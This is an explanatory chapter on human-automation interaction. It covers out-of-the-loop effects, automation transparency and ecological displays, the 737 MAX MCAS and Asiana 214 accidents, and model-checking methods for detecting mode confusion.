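Students in a simplified simulation may respond differently from people who have done a job for years. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures with a computerised procedure system, either by hand or at one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not significantly affect their workload or their performance after a failure. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, although the lumberjack effect predicts a decline.

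The data came from a 2002 experiment originally run for a different purpose. Jamieson and Skraaning describe it alongside three other nuclear studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power while the operators dealt with failures. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the recordings, performance data and interviews for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. They identified 17 probable cases, asked experts to examine them, and concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. The experiment shows that crews can cope with a great deal of automation. It cannot show whether they would have done better with less, because it varied the displays, staffing and scenario difficulty but not the degree of automation.

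Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the procedure experiment:

1. The wrong thing failed. A valve in the plant did not close, but the procedure system itself kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation that people have been relying on.
2. The test of awareness asked operators which measurements were important. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
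3. The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.
4. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference in performance after a failure.
5. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine operation with failure.

The first objection is the most damaging, because a system that helps crews manage faults should not make them worse at it while it is working, and might well make them better. The result is still useful to designers of such systems because it suggests that crews can rely on automated procedures and still deal with a stuck valve. It does not show what would happen if the procedure system gave the wrong instructions.

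The second objection is also strong. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the same questionnaire had detected differences between scenarios in other experiments. This shows that it measures something real, but not that it measures whether operators know the current state of the plant. The objection about the number of crews means that the experiment neither confirms nor refutes an effect on performance after a failure.

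The third objection depends on how far we can trust people's reports of their own awareness, and recent research on driving gives reason for caution. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment by George Nasser, Ben Morrison and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia. Participants drove about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. Those in the automated car rated their situation awareness higher, yet they travelled further before reacting both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and to surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

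The drivers felt more aware but responded later, whereas the nuclear crews felt less involved but did not perform measurably worse. Professionals may be better judges of their own limits, or the nuclear experiment may have missed a real decline in performance. Either way, a designer should not treat an operator's confidence as evidence that they are ready to take over.

Nasser and Morrison's work also shows why results from one industry may not apply to another. Morrison points out that pilots may have several minutes to detect and diagnose a problem, while drivers have seconds. Pilots also retrain when they get new automation. Drivers do not have to, and Nasser considers it unrealistic to expect them to train whenever they buy a car with new features. Car manufacturers therefore cannot rely on training, Bainbridge's main remedy for the loss of skill.

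Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have tested experienced operators in realistic settings, and they say it is an open question whether the effect applies there. That seems right, because the laboratory evidence makes slower recovery from failures likely enough that designers should test for it, but does not justify assuming the same slowdown for every operator and system.

### What counts as an automation failure

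The disagreement over the stuck valve led to a wider debate about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that some definitions are so narrow that researchers ignore many real accidents, because only a breakdown of the automation itself counts. They argue that other definitions include every misunderstanding about automation, which makes the term too broad to help predict what people will do.

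They proposed three categories of failure, each of which could also occur in the motorway car:

- In an elementary automation failure, part of the automation breaks down. For example, the lane-keeping software crashes and the car stops steering.
- In a systemic automation failure, the automation may work as designed but receive wrong data or meet conditions that it was not designed for. The car follows the old lane marking from the earlier example.
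- In a human-automation interaction breakdown, the design does not suit the people who use it. The driver believes that the car is steering when it is only controlling the speed, because the two settings look alike.

What an interface can do depends on the type of problem. A second computer can detect that the steering software has crashed and warn the driver. It may not detect that the car is following an outdated lane marking, so the driver has to compare the car's path with the road. When the driver has misunderstood which functions are on, nothing in the car has broken, and only a clearer design or better instruction will help.

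Other researchers accepted the need for broader thinking but questioned the categories. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, warns that such labels can influence who gets blamed. Investigators who read "automation failure" may examine the technology, while "human performance challenges" may lead them to the operator's training. Either way, they may overlook an organisation that knew about the problem. She also notes that a single cause can fit several categories. For example, operators may be unfamiliar with a system because of poor training or because its interface makes it hard to learn. She would allow several labels per case, and thinks the list could help organisations find hazards when they test their systems.

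Cooke argues in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* that researchers should look at the whole system of people and machines. Her example is the Boeing 737 MAX, where a sensor failed and Boeing had not drawn enough attention to the new automation that depended on it. Investigators who looked only at the sensor, the software or the pilots would miss part of the explanation.

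Cooke also describes an experiment in which teams of three operated a simulated drone. In some trials, a display of location information failed. In others, the failure came from a teammate who the participants believed was an artificial intelligence but who was really a person following the researchers' instructions. When the display failed, the two participants passed each other the missing information. When the supposed AI failed, they repeated their requests and often gave up, moving on without the photograph they needed. Some thought they must be at fault, because the AI should know the task better than they did. How people respond to a failure can thus depend on what they believe has failed, as well as on how much the system was doing for them.

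*Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) offers a complementary scheme that sorts failures into four classes by how people and automation interact. The scheme builds on an older distinction between acting from practised skill, from rules and from knowledge. It may be more useful for explaining why an operator responded badly, while Skraaning and Jamieson's is easier to apply when a team is listing what could go wrong.

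None of this fully answers the first objection to the nuclear experiment. As Wickens and colleagues describe the experiment, the procedure system worked throughout and the fault was in the equipment. Even under the wider definition, a stuck valve is an automation failure only if it also disrupts the automation or misleads the people using it.

### Choosing a degree of automation

If more automation improves routine operation and makes failures worse, the better choice depends partly on how often failures happen. Suppose a shipping company is comparing two designs for a ferry's steering system. With the less automated design, a routine trip costs 10 units in crew time and fuel, and a trip with an automation failure costs 1,000. The more automated design costs 5 units for a routine trip, but a trip with a failure costs 10,000 because the crew recovers more slowly. If *p* is the probability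 of a failure on any one trip, the expected cost of a trip is

(1 − *p*) × routine cost + *p* × failure cost.

| Failure rate | Less automated design | More automated design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 trips | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 trips | 10.1 | 6.0 |

The more automated design is cheaper only if the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,800 trips. The company would need about 5,400 trips without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below this, assuming that the trips were independent and took place in similar conditions. A few hundred successful trials would be very little help in choosing between the designs.

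The calculation uses a fixed cost per failure, but if the automation conundrum holds, this cost rises as failures become rarer because the crew has less practice and less reason to watch. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the more automated design remains cheaper until a failure costs about 51,000 units, roughly five times the original figure. The company therefore only needs to judge whether having the crew out of the loop could plausibly make a failure that expensive. An average cost may also be the wrong basis for a decision if failures could kill people, since a regulator may limit such accidents regardless of what the company saves on routine trips.

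The cost of a failure also depends on the interface and training. If better displays and regular practice halved that cost to 5,000 units for the more automated ferry, the expected cost per trip at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would fall from 15 to 10 units. The more automated ferry would then be cheaper at both failure rates, as long as the displays and practice added less than about one unit per trip.

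## What the interface must show

The ferry calculation assumed that better displays would halve the cost of a failure, but whether they do depends on what they show. An operator who may have to correct an automated system must follow both the physical process and the automation controlling it, and a display can show one and omit the other.

Human factors researchers use "transparency" to mean how well an interface shows the operator what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Engineers who build remote-controlled robots, by contrast, often call a robot arm transparent when the operator stops noticing it and seems to handle the object directly. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, describe both uses and suggest calling the first "apparency", a word they take from Sheridan and Verplank. The two meanings lead to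 different designs, because an engineer who wants the second kind tries to hide the automation.

### Six kinds of information

Suppose a driver is supervising the motorway car as it comes up behind a lorry, 900 metres before some roadworks. Six kinds of information about the automation could help:

- Current action: the car is steering and keeping a two-second gap to the lorry.
- Goal: it will return to 130 km/h, the speed the driver set, when the lane is clear.
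- Reasons: it has slowed down because of the lorry.
- Next action: it will move out to overtake in about five seconds.
- Confidence: the lane markings ahead are faint, so its estimate of the lane's position is less certain than usual.
- Distance from its limits: the manufacturer did not design the steering function for roadworks, which begin in 900 metres.

Designers can easily leave out the car's reasons for its actions. A driver who sees a roadworks sign and feels the car slow down may then conclude that the car has detected the roadworks, when it is slowing for a lorry. A lorry symbol beside the speed would correct that mistake.

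In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory sorted such information into three levels. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model follows Endsley's levels of perception, comprehension and projection. Level 1 covers the automation's current actions and goals, Level 2 adds its reasoning, and Level 3 adds its predictions and their uncertainty. In the car, the current action and goal belong to Level 1, the reasons to Level 2, and the next action and confidence to Level 3. The car's distance from its limits also fits Level 3 if the display projects when the car will reach them.

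Designers have applied the model to a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. The display showed the robot's current resources at Level 1, its priorities at Level 2 and the effect on its future resources at Level 3. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), includes this case.

The model works better as a checklist than as a prediction. Skraaning and colleagues found that research teams had put similar content at different levels, sometimes within a single design, which makes their results hard to compare. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted experiments to include a baseline without the added information. Task performance and trust improved with higher levels in some experiments, but the results for situation awareness were few and weak.

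### From supervising to standing by

The model does not specify which information an operator needs. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that the division of functions determines the operator's tasks, which in turn determine the information needed. Their review covers people who judge the automation's proposals, people who supervise it and intervene, and people who only monitor it, but none of these roles matches that of a standby. The standby entries below therefore come from reasoning about the task, and no experiment has yet tested them as a set.

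| Information | Supervising driver | Standby |
|---|---|---|
| Current action | The lane and vehicles the car is following, shown continuously | That the car is driving and the person may look away |
| Goal | Set speed, gap and intended lane | Destination and route |
| Reasons | Why the car is braking or changing lane, readable at a glance | Why the car is asking for help |
| Next action | The path for the next few seconds | What the car will do if nobody responds |
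| Confidence | Objects or lane lines the car may have wrong | None while the car drives; it must turn low confidence into an early request |
| Distance from limits | Nearby conditions that the car handles badly | Time left before the person has to be ready |

A continuous display of the car's confidence can help a supervising driver decide where to look. It does not help someone watching a film, so the car has to respond when its confidence is low. When a takeover request comes, the person on standby also has to catch up on the traffic.

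The time available also limits the form of the information. At four words a second, a twelve-word explanation takes three seconds to read. A standby driver with eight seconds may have time to read it, although the car would travel 108 metres while they did. A supervising driver with 1.3 seconds to correct a steering error would not have time, so any explanation has to come before the error or appear as a simple picture close to the line of sight.

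### Displays built around the physical process

All six kinds of information come from the automation, so they may be wrong when the automation is wrong. An operator can check them against the process itself if the display shows how the process should behave. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed this idea, called ecological interface design, in the early 1990s.

The designer first analyses what the plant is for, then which physical laws constrain it, which functions it needs, and which pumps and valves perform them. This analysis determines what the display must contain. The designer then chooses graphics that make a broken physical relationship easy to see, for example as two bars that should be equal but are not. Operators can monitor routine changes by eye and still have the facts they need to reason about an unfamiliar problem.

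Bainbridge's leaking tank shows the benefit of displaying flows as well as the level. The controller opens the inlet valve to keep the level constant, so the level gauge doesn't reveal the leak. But if the display shows 50 kilograms of water entering each second and 47 leaving through the outlet while the level stays constant, three kilograms a second must be escaping. The operator can discover this long before the valve is fully open, even if nobody anticipated a leak in that place.

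*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested ecological displays for the turbine side of a boiling water reactor. One covers the condenser, where seawater cools the steam from the turbines and turns it back into water. The display groups readings under mass and energy and puts heat loss beside heat gain.

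Suppose the plant sends 2,400 megawatts of heat to the condenser and pumps 60 tonnes of seawater through it every second. Warming a kilogram of seawater by one degree takes about 4 kilojoules, so the seawater should warm by 10 °C. If the display shows a rise of only 8 °C, 480 megawatts are unaccounted for. An instrument may be wrong, or heat may be building up in the condenser. The operator can investigate both possibilities before a reading reaches its alarm limit.

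Six licensed crews did the experiment in a full-scale simulator of a 1,200-megawatt plant like their own. Each crew used three kinds of display. The traditional ones reproduced the plant's wall panels as diagrams of pipes and equipment, the advanced ones added small trend graphs and some new graphics, and the ecological ones followed Vicente and Rasmussen's method. The crews could solve the problem with a written procedure in half of the scenarios, and no procedure applied in the rest. A process expert scored what the turbine operators did in the five to ten minutes before the first alarm and in the 30 to 40 minutes after it.

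The ecological displays had a marked advantage before the first alarm in the scenarios without a procedure. Elsewhere, Lau and colleagues found little difference between the displays. The combined effect of display, scenario and phase explained 12% of the variation in scores, after a statistical adjustment for workload. The theory had also predicted an advantage after the alarm, when operators had to solve the unfamiliar problem, but none appeared. The result needs repeating, because the study had only six crews and an expert who could presumably see which display they were using. Still, when an unforeseen fault has no alarm, operators most need the display to help them detect it early.

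### Transparency in a nuclear control room

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with licensed crews in full-scale nuclear simulators. The first two dealt with automation of individual plant components. Jamieson and Skraaning distinguish five types:

- Interlocks block an action when it would be unsafe.
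- Controllers regulate values such as temperature and pressure.
- Limitations keep values within their operating range.
- Protections keep values within their safety limits.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order.

These devices can act without the operator noticing. The transparent interface marked their activity beside the affected component, offered more detailed displays of the controllers and programs, and gave spoken messages.

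Across these two experiments, according to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews with the transparent interface responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations, achieved more of their goals and reported a lower workload. The first experiment showed no difference in self-rated awareness. In the second, awareness improved when the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed, which suggests that Chen's Level 2 information can be worth adding.

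The third experiment was the 2009 study of automated plant start-up that Jamieson and Skraaning had searched for out-of-the-loop cases. Separate displays listed the automation's past, current and planned actions, its place in the sequence and any alerts. The displays did not measurably change the crews' awareness, workload or success in reaching their goals, but crews with them detected fewer process deviations and checked the plant's systems less often than crews without them.

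Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. The first two experiments also had some separate displays, so the separation probably does not fully explain the result. The crews were unfamiliar with automation that controlled an entire plant, and the experiment also varied staffing and scenario difficulty. Skraaning and Jamieson recommend caution when applying transparency to this kind of automation. The drop in detections supports a narrower lesson for designers, to test whether operators still notice changes in the plant once a display about the automation has been added.

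### Displays for silent failures

In a silent failure, the automation makes a mistake without warning, as when the motorway car follows the old lane marking. A display can still show what the software has detected and plans to do, so the driver can compare this with the road.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 48 drivers in a motion simulator. A projected display overlaid information on the view of the road. One group saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half by night.

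Each driver experienced six silent failures, in which the car never asked the driver to take over. The hazards included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. During each failure, the display left out the box around the hazard, showed a path that ran into it, or did both. After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness and their trust in the car.

| Display | Self-rated awareness | Trust | Successful takeovers |
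|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.61 points higher than with no display | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 points higher | No significant difference |
| Both | No significant difference; 0.45 points lower than with objects alone | 20.8 points higher | No significant difference |

Drivers averaged 5.2 points for awareness and 45.7 for trust across the experiment. They took over successfully in about 85% of the recorded events. They did so an average of 1.1 seconds later when the hazard was hidden at first than when it was visible, which left them much less time to avoid a collision.

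Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, because in their statistical model all three were associated with higher awareness, which was associated with more successful takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after they knew how the event had ended, so a driver who had just avoided a pedestrian may have felt more aware because of that success. The experiment also had only 12 drivers per display and a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it does not rule out a useful benefit.

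The paper's statistics show slightly lower self-rated awareness at night, but its discussion describes a "night-time vigilance effect" with higher awareness. Successful takeovers were clearly less common at night, so a designer should not count on darkness to make drivers more careful.

A missing box is hard to notice, because the driver has to see the pedestrian and then see that the display has not marked them. A path drawn through the pedestrian is more obvious, if the driver is looking. Both cues require attention to the road, so neither would help a driver on standby.

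### When more information does harm

Giving operators extra information about the automation, known as transparency, seems to increase their workload only rarely, although some designers worry that it will overload operators, slow them down or make them trust the automation too much. Van de Merwe and colleagues selected 17 experiments from 1,575 papers, and only two of them found that transparency increased workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, they had more text to read and reported more physical effort. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues later found that transparency improved the situation awareness of 34 ship navigators without adding to their workload.

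The benefits of transparency depended on what people had to do. It generally helped people who judged the automation's proposals or who supervised it and could intervene. The results were unclear for people who only monitored it, partly because few of those experiments measured performance. Twelve of the review's 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, so it provides limited evidence about professional operators.

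The effect on speed is less consistent. Four experiments in the review timed responses to proposals. With more transparency, responses were faster in two, slower in one and no different in the other. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites a later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that found a medium average gain in speed and a large gain in accuracy. An average gain does not mean that a driver with 1.3 seconds can use an explanation. The objection about time holds when someone has to read or compare information during an emergency, but is much weaker when they can study it beforehand.

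Unearned trust is the more serious problem. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that transparency can bias people towards agreeing with advice even as it makes their decisions more accurate. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants used an imperfect decision aid to choose unmanned vehicles for missions, and could check its advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. Greater transparency made them check less often but did not make their decisions more accurate. In the silent-failure experiment, drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car more, although it had just failed in every event they rated.

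However, agreeing with an aid more often sometimes improves decisions. In an earlier ship-steering experiment that Pharmer and colleagues describe, students followed the aid's advice 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. If they had rejected its advice at random, they would have chosen the better direction in only 0.71 × 0.87 + 0.29 × 0.13 = 66% of cases, compared with 87% if they had always agreed. But an operator who always agrees cannot safeguard against the aid's errors.

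In a new version of the experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students beforehand which factors the aid considered. These students followed its advice more often and steered more safely than those in the earlier experiment. But the aid now also took into account the rules for passing other ships, so the improvement may have come from advice that made more sense to the students as well as from the explanation.

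In a second experiment, adding the aid's confidence to its recommendations had no benefit. Tatasciore and colleagues likewise found that confidence information did not make people use automation more accurately. Confidence therefore has the weakest case for being displayed of the six kinds of information, at least as a rating attached to advice. Designers who want operators to catch errors should prioritize evidence that operators can check independently, such as the radar picture or the heat balance. An explanation that relies on the same faulty sensor as the advice may only make the error more convincing.

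### Hidden automation in the Boeing 737 MAX

A designer may decide to show nothing if more information can distract the operator. This works well for electronic stability control, which automatically brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. Skraaning and colleagues credit it with saving thousands of lives a year and see little reason to explain to drivers how it works. It acts faster than a driver could read a message, and drivers rarely need to counteract it.

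Boeing made a similar choice for the 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward and higher, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like the older models, partly because retraining pilots is expensive, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted during manual flight when a sensor indicated too high an angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

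Pilots did not know that MCAS existed because Boeing, with the approval of the US aviation regulator, left it out of the flight crew operations manual and the training for pilots moving to the MAX. Skraaning and colleagues quote minutes in which Boeing staff warned that presenting MCAS as a new function might increase the "certification and training impact". Boeing also considered a light to indicate an MCAS failure, but later combined it with the failure light for an older system that adjusts the stabiliser.

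In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty angle-of-attack readings caused MCAS to push down the noses of Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Pilots could see the trim wheels turn as the stabiliser moved, but an older system also turned those wheels, so pilots could not tell from the movement what was causing it. A light for MCAS failures might well have stayed off, because MCAS was working as designed on false data.

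Comparing the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could have exposed the error, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing acknowledged in May 2019 that the alert for a disagreement between the sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. It did not work on either aircraft that crashed. Even with the alert, the Lion Air crew would have had little reason to connect a disagreement with the movement of the nose, since they had never heard of MCAS, which linked the two.

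Boeing told pilots about MCAS after the first accident, but this did not prevent the second. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) argues that an overseer must be able to intervene as well as understand the system. Ethiopia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that the crew of flight 302 cut the power to the stabiliser's electric motor, as Boeing's instructions required, and then could not move the stabiliser by hand. The power later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

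## Mode confusion and how to detect it in a design

The crew of the first 737 MAX to crash did not know about MCAS, but operators can also misjudge automation they know well if they are wrong about which mode it is in. A mode is a state of the system that determines how it responds to an input or event. If the driver of the motorway car lets go of the wheel, the car stays in its lane when it is steering itself, but drifts out when it is only controlling its speed.

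Bredereke and Lankenau describe mode confusion as a mismatch between a machine's observed behaviour and the user's mental model of it. An automation surprise occurs when the user notices that the automation has done something unexpected. The surprise may come long after the false belief forms, because two modes can behave identically until some event makes them respond differently.

### Why autonomy multiplies modes

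Each automated function multiplies the number of possible combinations of settings. Suppose the motorway car's speed control can be off, hold a fixed speed or follow the vehicle ahead, its steering can be off or on, and its lane changes can be off, on request or automatic. That gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, and another on-off function would double the number. The designer may block some combinations, but then the driver has to know which ones.

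Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, count at least five ways for pilots of an automated airliner to change altitude. They also note that early automation changed mode only when the operator told it to, whereas later systems also change mode when they reach a target or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. For example, if a Boeing 737-300 pilot selects too steep a climb, the autopilot abandons the selected climb rate to protect the airspeed. An operator can therefore be wrong about the current mode without having touched anything.

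The effect of a command can also depend on a condition that the operator has not noticed. In 1990, an airliner crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after a pilot selected a lower altitude. Sarter and Woods explain that because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, the selection put the automation into a descent mode that set the engines to idle and ignored the programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact.

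### What pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods surveyed pilots of the 737-300, whose flight management system can follow a programmed route and altitude profile. Of the 135 who replied, about two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Only 15% of the pilots who received the survey replied, and those with problems to report may have been more likely to reply. The pilots' descriptions, which are more informative than the percentages, included 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded and 38 of difficulty understanding how the system calculated or flew a descent.

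The researchers then built these problems into a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots took part, of whom 14 had experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, but many did poorly in unusual situations:

- Just before take-off, the instructor asked how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen pilots left out this step.
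- Seven knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway signals. Another seven suggested a mixture of methods that would work and methods that would not.
- When the signal for the descent path failed, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display from which the indication had disappeared.

The pilots described the abandoned take-off without performing it, so some might have corrected themselves when the levers moved. But some who made mistakes could state the relevant facts when asked later, which suggests that classroom knowledge may not come to mind when a pilot needs it. The slow response to the failed signal shows how easily people can overlook a missing indication, like the missing box in the silent-failure experiment.

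Experience helped less with rare events than with some other tasks, such as activating a mode to pursue a newly entered target. Five of the six trainees failed to do this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots.

### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 struck a seawall at San Francisco airport, and three of its 291 passengers died. A trainee captain was flying, with an instructor beside him and a third pilot observing. The weather was clear, but the radio signal that normally guides the descent was out of service. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) retraces the approach from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report.

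An aircraft can control its speed with engine thrust or by raising and lowering its nose. On the 777, the autothrottle controls thrust and the autopilot controls the nose, so control of speed can pass between them. Control of speed changed several times during the approach.

| Position | Pilot's action | Autopilot's vertical mode | Autothrottle mode | What controlled the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
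| 6,300 feet | Descent already under way | Flight level change | Hold | Autopilot |
| 4,300 feet, 12 nautical miles out | Selected a descent of 1,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed | Speed | Autothrottle |
| Below 2,250 feet, less than 5.4 miles out | Selected flight level change | Flight level change | Thrust | Autopilot |
| Moments later | Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | Off | Hold | Only the pilots |

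The aircraft was too high for most of the approach. When the controller asked for 180 knots, the autopilot raised the nose to slow down, which reduced the descent rate to 300 feet per minute. The trainee later selected a descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute, briefly increased it to 1,500, then returned to 1,000, which was too slow to regain the correct path. At 5.4 miles the aircraft was still 450 feet above that path. He then set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, as pilots do in case they have to abandon the landing.

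Less than a minute later, he selected flight level change to descend faster. That mode takes the aircraft to the selected altitude. The aircraft was now below that altitude, so the autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle added power. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle in hold mode, in which it leaves the levers where they are. He believed it would still maintain the selected speed.

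The pilots had another chance to restore automatic speed control when they switched off the flight directors, which display steering guidance. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) explains that if both switches had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode and kept the aircraft at 137 knots. The two switches were never off together; the trainee's was off, and the instructor's ended up on.

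At 500 feet the speed was exactly 137 knots, but it was still falling, and the engines were still at idle. At about 200 feet, lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was far too low, and the trainee pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward at 114 knots or slightly less. The stall warning began at 103 knots and 39 feet, and the aircraft hit the seawall about three seconds later.

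The display showed the change to hold mode and highlighted it for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed. NTSB investigator William Bramble says in AeroSafety World that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the trainee at least 24. They were busy with the landing checklist and the descent rate, and believed that the autothrottle was controlling the speed. The trainee also expected it to "wake up" if the aircraft became too slow, but this feature did not work in hold mode. A ground instructor said he had warned the trainee's class about this exception.

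Boeing and Asiana disagreed about the design. Boeing, quoted in AIN's *Asiana critical Boeing 777s autothrottle design* (2014), cited "numerous cues" to the falling speed and the incorrect thrust. Asiana wanted an audible warning when the autothrottle stops maintaining speed, and KQED reported that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. The NTSB criticised the crew's flying and monitoring, but also listed the automation's complexity and Boeing's and Asiana's poor explanations of it as contributing factors. This seems fair. Mode confusion did not make the approach too high, and a crew that watched the airspeed could have landed safely or climbed away. But the display showed "hold" both at 6,300 feet, when the autopilot was controlling the speed, and later, when no automation was controlling it.

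### Comparing the machine with the user's model

Designers can look for such ambiguities before anyone uses the system. In 2002, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann described a method that uses two state machines, each a list of states and the events that lead from one to another. The machine model describes what the system does, including its automatic changes. The user model describes what someone would expect the system to do, based on the display and the training. The designer also specifies which differences in behaviour matter to the user's task.

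Both models start in matching states and receive the same events. If the machine is in state *q*, the user model is in state *p* and event *e* occurs, the pair moves from (*q*, *p*) to

(*δ*(*q*, *e*), *γ*(*p*, *e*)),

where *δ* gives the machine's next state and *γ* gives the state the user expects. An event that the user cannot perceive leaves *p* unchanged. A computer follows every possible event from every pair it reaches and reports any pair in which the machine's behaviour differs from the user's expectation. It also looks for changes that the machine can make but the user model omits, and for changes that the user expects but the machine cannot make. The search always ends, because *m* machine states and *n* user states can form at most *m* × *n* pairs.

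Consider a simple autopilot that either holds an altitude or climbs to a selected one. Its display reads HOLD or CLIMB, and its manual says that in CLIMB the aircraft levels off at the selected altitude. The actual rules are slightly more complicated:

- Pressing the climb button starts a climb that will end at the selected altitude.
- When the aircraft reaches that altitude, the autopilot changes to HOLD automatically.
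- Turning the altitude knob during a climb cancels the level-off, so that the aircraft does not stop at a number the pilot is only passing through. Pushing the knob restores the level-off.

The machine therefore has three states, but the display and the manual describe only two. Suppose the aircraft is climbing from 3,000 feet to a selected altitude of 5,000 feet when a controller clears it to 6,000.

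| Event | Actual state | Display | State the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Holding 3,000 feet | HOLD | Holding |
| Pilot presses the climb button | Climbing, will level off | CLIMB | Climbing, will level off |
| Pilot turns the knob to 6,000 | Climbing, will not level off | CLIMB | Climbing, will level off |
| Aircraft reaches 6,000 feet | Still climbing | CLIMB | Holding |

The search finds an error after three events. The display still reads CLIMB at the end, so an attentive pilot could notice the problem, but only after the aircraft has passed its target altitude. Climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, it would reach the level of another aircraft at 7,000 feet in 40 seconds.

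The designer can fix this by making the display show NO LEVEL-OFF beside CLIMB whenever the level-off is cancelled, and by explaining the indication in the manual. The user model then has three states, and a new search reaches only three pairs, all of which match. Correcting the manual alone would not be enough, because the pilot would have to remember whether they had pushed the knob. Alternatively, the system could restore the level-off automatically when the knob stops turning, so the pilot has no extra state to track.

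### What a clean result establishes

If the search finds no errors, no sequence of the modelled events, however rare, will mislead a user who reads the display and has learned the manual correctly. A simulator trial cannot establish this, because it covers only the sequences its participants go through. But the result does not apply to users who do not read the display. The flight 214 crew did not notice the change to hold mode, and a more precise label in the same place might not have helped them.

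The result also depends on the user model, which designers usually derive from what operators should have learned. The trainee on flight 214 believed that the autothrottle always controlled the speed. A team can put such a belief in a second user model and repeat the search to see its effects, but first they have to discover that operators hold it. Interviews, simulator sessions and incident reports can help.

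A check can also miss an ambiguity if its model covers too little of the system. A check of the 777's autothrottle alone could treat hold mode as one state with one label, because the ambiguity appears only if the model also includes the autopilot. But combined models grow quickly. For example, ten subsystems with four modes each have over a million combinations. A model without a clock also treats an indication that appears a minute before the pilot must act the same as one that appears a second before.

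*HIFuzz* (2023), a paper on testing small drones, adds that designers of new kinds of system are unlikely to anticipate everything users will do. Its method is to assume the system is flawed and try many unusual combinations of inputs to find failures. This can reveal behaviour missing from the model but, unlike a complete search, cannot show that no errors remain, so the two methods are best used together.

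### Formal checks in recent work

Researchers have applied these checks to specifications, finished software and models of people. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, examined a specification for adaptive cruise control. They found 23 transitions where the specification allowed more than one result, so two manufacturers could follow it and build cars that behave differently. In 52 transitions, the interface did not adequately communicate the system's internal state. It is especially useful to find such gaps in a specification because every car built from it could inherit them.

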